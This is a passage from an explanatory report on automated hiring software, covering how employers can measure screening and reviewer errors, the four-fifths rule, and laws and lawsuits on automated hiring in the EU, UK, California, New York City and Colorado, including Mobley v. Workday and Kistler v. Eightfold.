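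The employer could measure *d* directly by writing 50 applications from clearly qualified people, marking them for rejection, and mixing them in with the real ones. If the recruiter overturns 15 of these rejections, *d* is about 30%, and the employer can be 95% confident that it is between 18% and 45%. Measuring *f* would also require correctly marked cases. Planted errors might also keep recruiters alert, since people in the laboratory checked an aid more carefully after seeing it fail.

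Sampling rejected applications estimates the software's own errors. If a recruiter reads 100 of the 740 rejected applications and finds 3 qualified people, the likely total among the 740 is about 22, but it could be from about 5 to 60. The recruiter should read the applications without knowing what the software decided, ideally with some that it passed mixed in. Otherwise, as in ordinary review, the recruiter may agree with wrong rejections.

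Authority to overrule is the hardest of these to get right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired turned out worse on average. The review warns that less discretion is not better in every setting. A manager who knows something the test missed should be able to act on it, but the employer should record each exception and later check how those hires worked out.

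That check covers only the people a manager accepts, so the employer might reasonably require a second opinion before a recruiter rejects someone the software passed.

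## What does the law require when hiring is automated?

Recruiters miss many of the errors that hiring software makes, yet several laws on automated hiring rely on a person being there to catch them. Other laws regulate how well the tool works, how it affects different groups of applicants, or what the employer has to tell them. In December 2026 the main ones stand like this:

| Law | What it mainly requires in hiring | Position |
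| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on decisions that software makes alone | In force |
| EU: AI Act | Accuracy, testing and human oversight | Starts 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards when no person is meaningfully involved | In force |
| California: civil rights regulations | No discrimination through automated tools | In force since October 2025 |
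| California: privacy rules | Notice, and an opt-out or appeal, when software replaces a person | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit, and notice | In force |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review on request | Starts 1 January 2027, but a court order delays enforcement |

### When does a human reviewer count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer can still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract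 or on consent must let applicants give their side, contest the decision and have a person step in.

Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications has a weaker case, since a recruiter who spent a minute on each would finish in about 17 hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

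Under the same guidance, an employer can't escape the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter press "approve all". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. A system at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which acts only after somebody approves, can therefore still be solely automated in law.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap, because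 Article 22 would not have covered the agency and the bank could not have explained the score.

The reasoning extends easily to hiring. If an employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor's score may legally count as the decision, even though a recruiter sends every rejection. The court gave no percentage for how often the employer's decisions must match the score for this to apply, so it is unclear whether the score still counts as the decision if a recruiter overrules it one time in ten.

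The UK had the same rule as the EU until February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer may now generally reject applicants by a solely automated decision, meaning one with no "meaningful human involvement". The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, contest the result and have a person intervene. The old restrictions remain where the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most applicants, then, the UK now guarantees human involvement only after a rejection and only if they ask for it, which they have little reason to do unless they suspect a mistake.

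Human involvement matters even more under California's privacy rules, which apply only when software makes a significant decision without it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who presses "approve all" on 740 proposed rejections fails this test. A recruiter who spends twelve hours reading them would probably pass, and the employer would then be outside the rules even if the recruiter found none of the 20 wrong rejections.

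Colorado's law, by contrast, applies even if a person reviews every output, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who looks at a ranking and mostly interviews the people at the top. The manager makes the final choice, but the ranking may still have materially influenced it.

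The law also has an unusually demanding definition of human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". The last condition responds directly to automation bias, though it seems hard to check in a single case. But a rejected applicant has to request the review, and the employer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence under rules the state adopted on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The relevant factors include the possible harm to the person and the cost of the review.

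California's strictest rule on human review, SB 947, doesn't cover hiring. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It covers only discipline and dismissal, whereas an earlier, broader version would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that version, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

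SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on software for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the person can use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. The first option is weak because a manager who looks only at the software's data may confirm its mistakes, as Michigan's fraud investigators did.

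### Which laws require the tool to work?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating reliability directly. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must test such a system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, keep its accuracy at an "appropriate" level throughout its life, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The design must also let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

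The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. That is reasonable for a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control, but it leaves the word open to wide interpretation. The strict screener that rejected half of the qualified applicants could still have a stated accuracy of 90%. The technical standards meant to fill in the detail are late.

Partly because of that delay, the EU postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act a few days before the deadline. For recruitment systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

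Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch a screener in November 2027 and avoid the accuracy requirements as long as it didn't change the design significantly. This gives vendors an odd incentive not to redesign older systems, which may need it most.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed the duties but made mostly cosmetic changes.

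Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates. The ban applies even if a person reviews the system's output. The Act's preamble gives the limited reliability of such systems as one reason for the ban.

Under California's privacy rules, an employer whose software makes hiring decisions alone must normally offer applicants either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the employer is exempt if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Letting evidence that the software works replace a human appeal is sensible in principle, but the rule doesn't specify how well the software has to work or how the employer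 should show it.

### What does the four-fifths rule measure?

Discrimination law covers outcomes for groups. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies published in 1978 as a rule of thumb. Under it, a selection method has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

Suppose the employer's 1,000 applicants come from two groups of 500, with 120 qualified people in group A and 80 in group B. The software passes 140 people from group A (28%) and 120 from group B (24%). The ratio is 24/28, or 0.86, so it meets the rule. Here it is next to a lottery that picks 260 people at random and an imaginary screener that never makes a mistake:

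| Screener | Passed from A | Passed from B | Ratio | Qualified people rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employer's software | 140 | 120 | 0.86 | 2 from A, 18 from B |
| A lottery | About 130 | About 130 | About 1 | About 89 from A, 59 from B |
| A perfect screener | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | None |

The system with no errors is the only one that fails the rule. The employer's software meets the rule even though it rejects 22.5% of the qualified people in group B and under 2% of those in group A. It makes up for those rejections by passing 58 unqualified people from group B.

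The rule can't detect this because it uses only selection rates. That is also its main practical advantage, because an employer can calculate the ratio from its own records on the day it sends the rejections, without knowing who was qualified.

Failing the rule doesn't make a tool unlawful. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under federal law on race and sex discrimination, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The perfect screener should meet that standard. This requirement for evidence of validity is much older than the AI Act, but it applies only after someone shows a disparity, so an employer using the lottery wouldn't have to provide any. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact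 cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

California's civil rights regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools, including ones that only help a person decide. Employers must keep the tools' data for four years. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how good and recent the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results.

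### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often candidates are selected, or how often they receive above-average scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity, and compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

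The audit doesn't check whether the tool picks the right people, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing it for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

Few employers seem to publish the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The title reflects the difficulty of telling whether the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they do. An employer with no audit might be breaking the law, or it might have decided that its recruiters have enough say for the law not to apply.

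The city hasn't done much to find out which. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising when applicants can't easily tell that an employer used a tool.

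### Mobley v. Workday

The largest lawsuit over automated hiring is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which convinced Mobley that no person had read his application.

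The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disproportionately screen out people by race, age and disability, partly through indirect signals such as gaps in employment. Workday denies this. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

No court has decided who is right. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may argue and whom they may represent:

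- In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday acts as the employers' "agent" to go forward. Some commentary, including Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, presents this as a finding that Workday is an agent, but the judge ruled only that the allegation was plausible enough to continue.
- In May 2025 the judge provisionally certified a nationwide group for the age claim, so that applicants could be notified and join.
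- On 22 June 2026 the judge let most of the amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law from people who live and applied elsewhere. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), the judge dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which it says would cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up.

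If that is right, it is a reasonable objection to treating all the applicants alike. But if the tools behave differently at every employer, a vendor's general assurance that it has tested them gives each Workday customer only weak evidence about its own setup.

### What must applicants be told?

Most of Colorado's law concerns disclosure. An employer must give notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the employer must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to correct inaccurate data and request a review. Applicants can correct facts, such as ten years of experience that a parser lost, but not scores or predictions. If the software read their experience correctly but undervalued it, their only remedy would be the review.

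Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed a duty of care and required a risk management programme and impact assessments, but it never took effect. Its replacement removed all three, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The new law doesn't require employers to measure how often their tools are wrong. It requires developers to tell customers about known limitations, which gives developers little reason to look for others.

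Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted for less than half of one additional position to implement the law. It is also uncertain when enforcement will start, because the AI company xAI has sued to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies in the meantime.

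*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, tests whether a much older disclosure law already covers applicant scores. Two applicants allege that Eightfold, a hiring platform, collected data about them from outside their applications and secretly scored candidates from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. They also allege that employers often discarded low scorers before anyone read their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide.

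The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which would entitle applicants to be told about them, see them and dispute errors. They don't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) explains that the court may have to decide whether a vendor like Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that the plaintiffs seek $100 to $1,000 per violation under federal law. For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, that would total $10 million to $100 million.

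If the plaintiffs are right about the law, the 1970 Act's accuracy requirement would also apply. The Act requires reporting agencies to use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a report. This would help an applicant whose profile lists the wrong degree, but might not help one with a correct profile and a score that predicts nothing.

### Proof of reliability, or a person's presence?

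The laws in force generally require human involvement, a notice or a comparison between groups. The main exception is the AI Act's accuracy duties, which take effect in a year. Under other laws, evidence that a tool works is mostly used as a defence or to qualify for an exemption.

There is a decent case for relying on people. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a reviewer exists, has training and can overturn a decision, but would struggle to check whether a tool picks the best nurses. A person can also deal with an applicant whose circumstances no test designer anticipated. And many people think they are owed a human hearing on something as important as a job, even if the human is no more accurate than the tool.

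But an employer can satisfy a rule that requires a human reviewer, such as California's, with a careful reviewer who catches no errors. If the aim is fewer wrong rejections, the law should at some point require a count of them.

Employers object to both approaches, mainly because of cost. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months to comply once the rules were final. Crenshaw also said that employers with many suppliers couldn't name every source of personal data, and that revealing scores could help people work out how a model operates and game it.

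Crenshaw's best point concerns the October draft's presumption that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it. A good recruiter and a good tool will often agree because both are right, so the presumption partly penalises accuracy. However, the draft let employers rebut it by showing that the reviewer had independently considered substantial information. Without some presumption, an employer could claim that its recruiters had ignored the score.

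At $20 for a careful reading, reviewing all 740 of the employer's rejections would cost $14,800. Colorado's law allows rejected applicants to ask for a review. If one in ten did, the cost would be $1,480, but the 20 people who were wrongly rejected might not be among those who asked.

Human review costs about the same for each application, whereas a vendor can spread the cost of a test over all its customers, and Workday says it has more than 11,500. This difference favours performance rules for widely used tools and human review for a small employer with an unusual one. The saving shrinks if each customer configures the tool differently, because each would then also need some evidence from its own setup.

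To test for bias, an employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law protects strictly. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had special permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extended this permission to developers and users of AI systems generally, when using the data is strictly necessary. However, none of the laws in the table expressly requires an employer to reread a random sample of the applications its software rejected.
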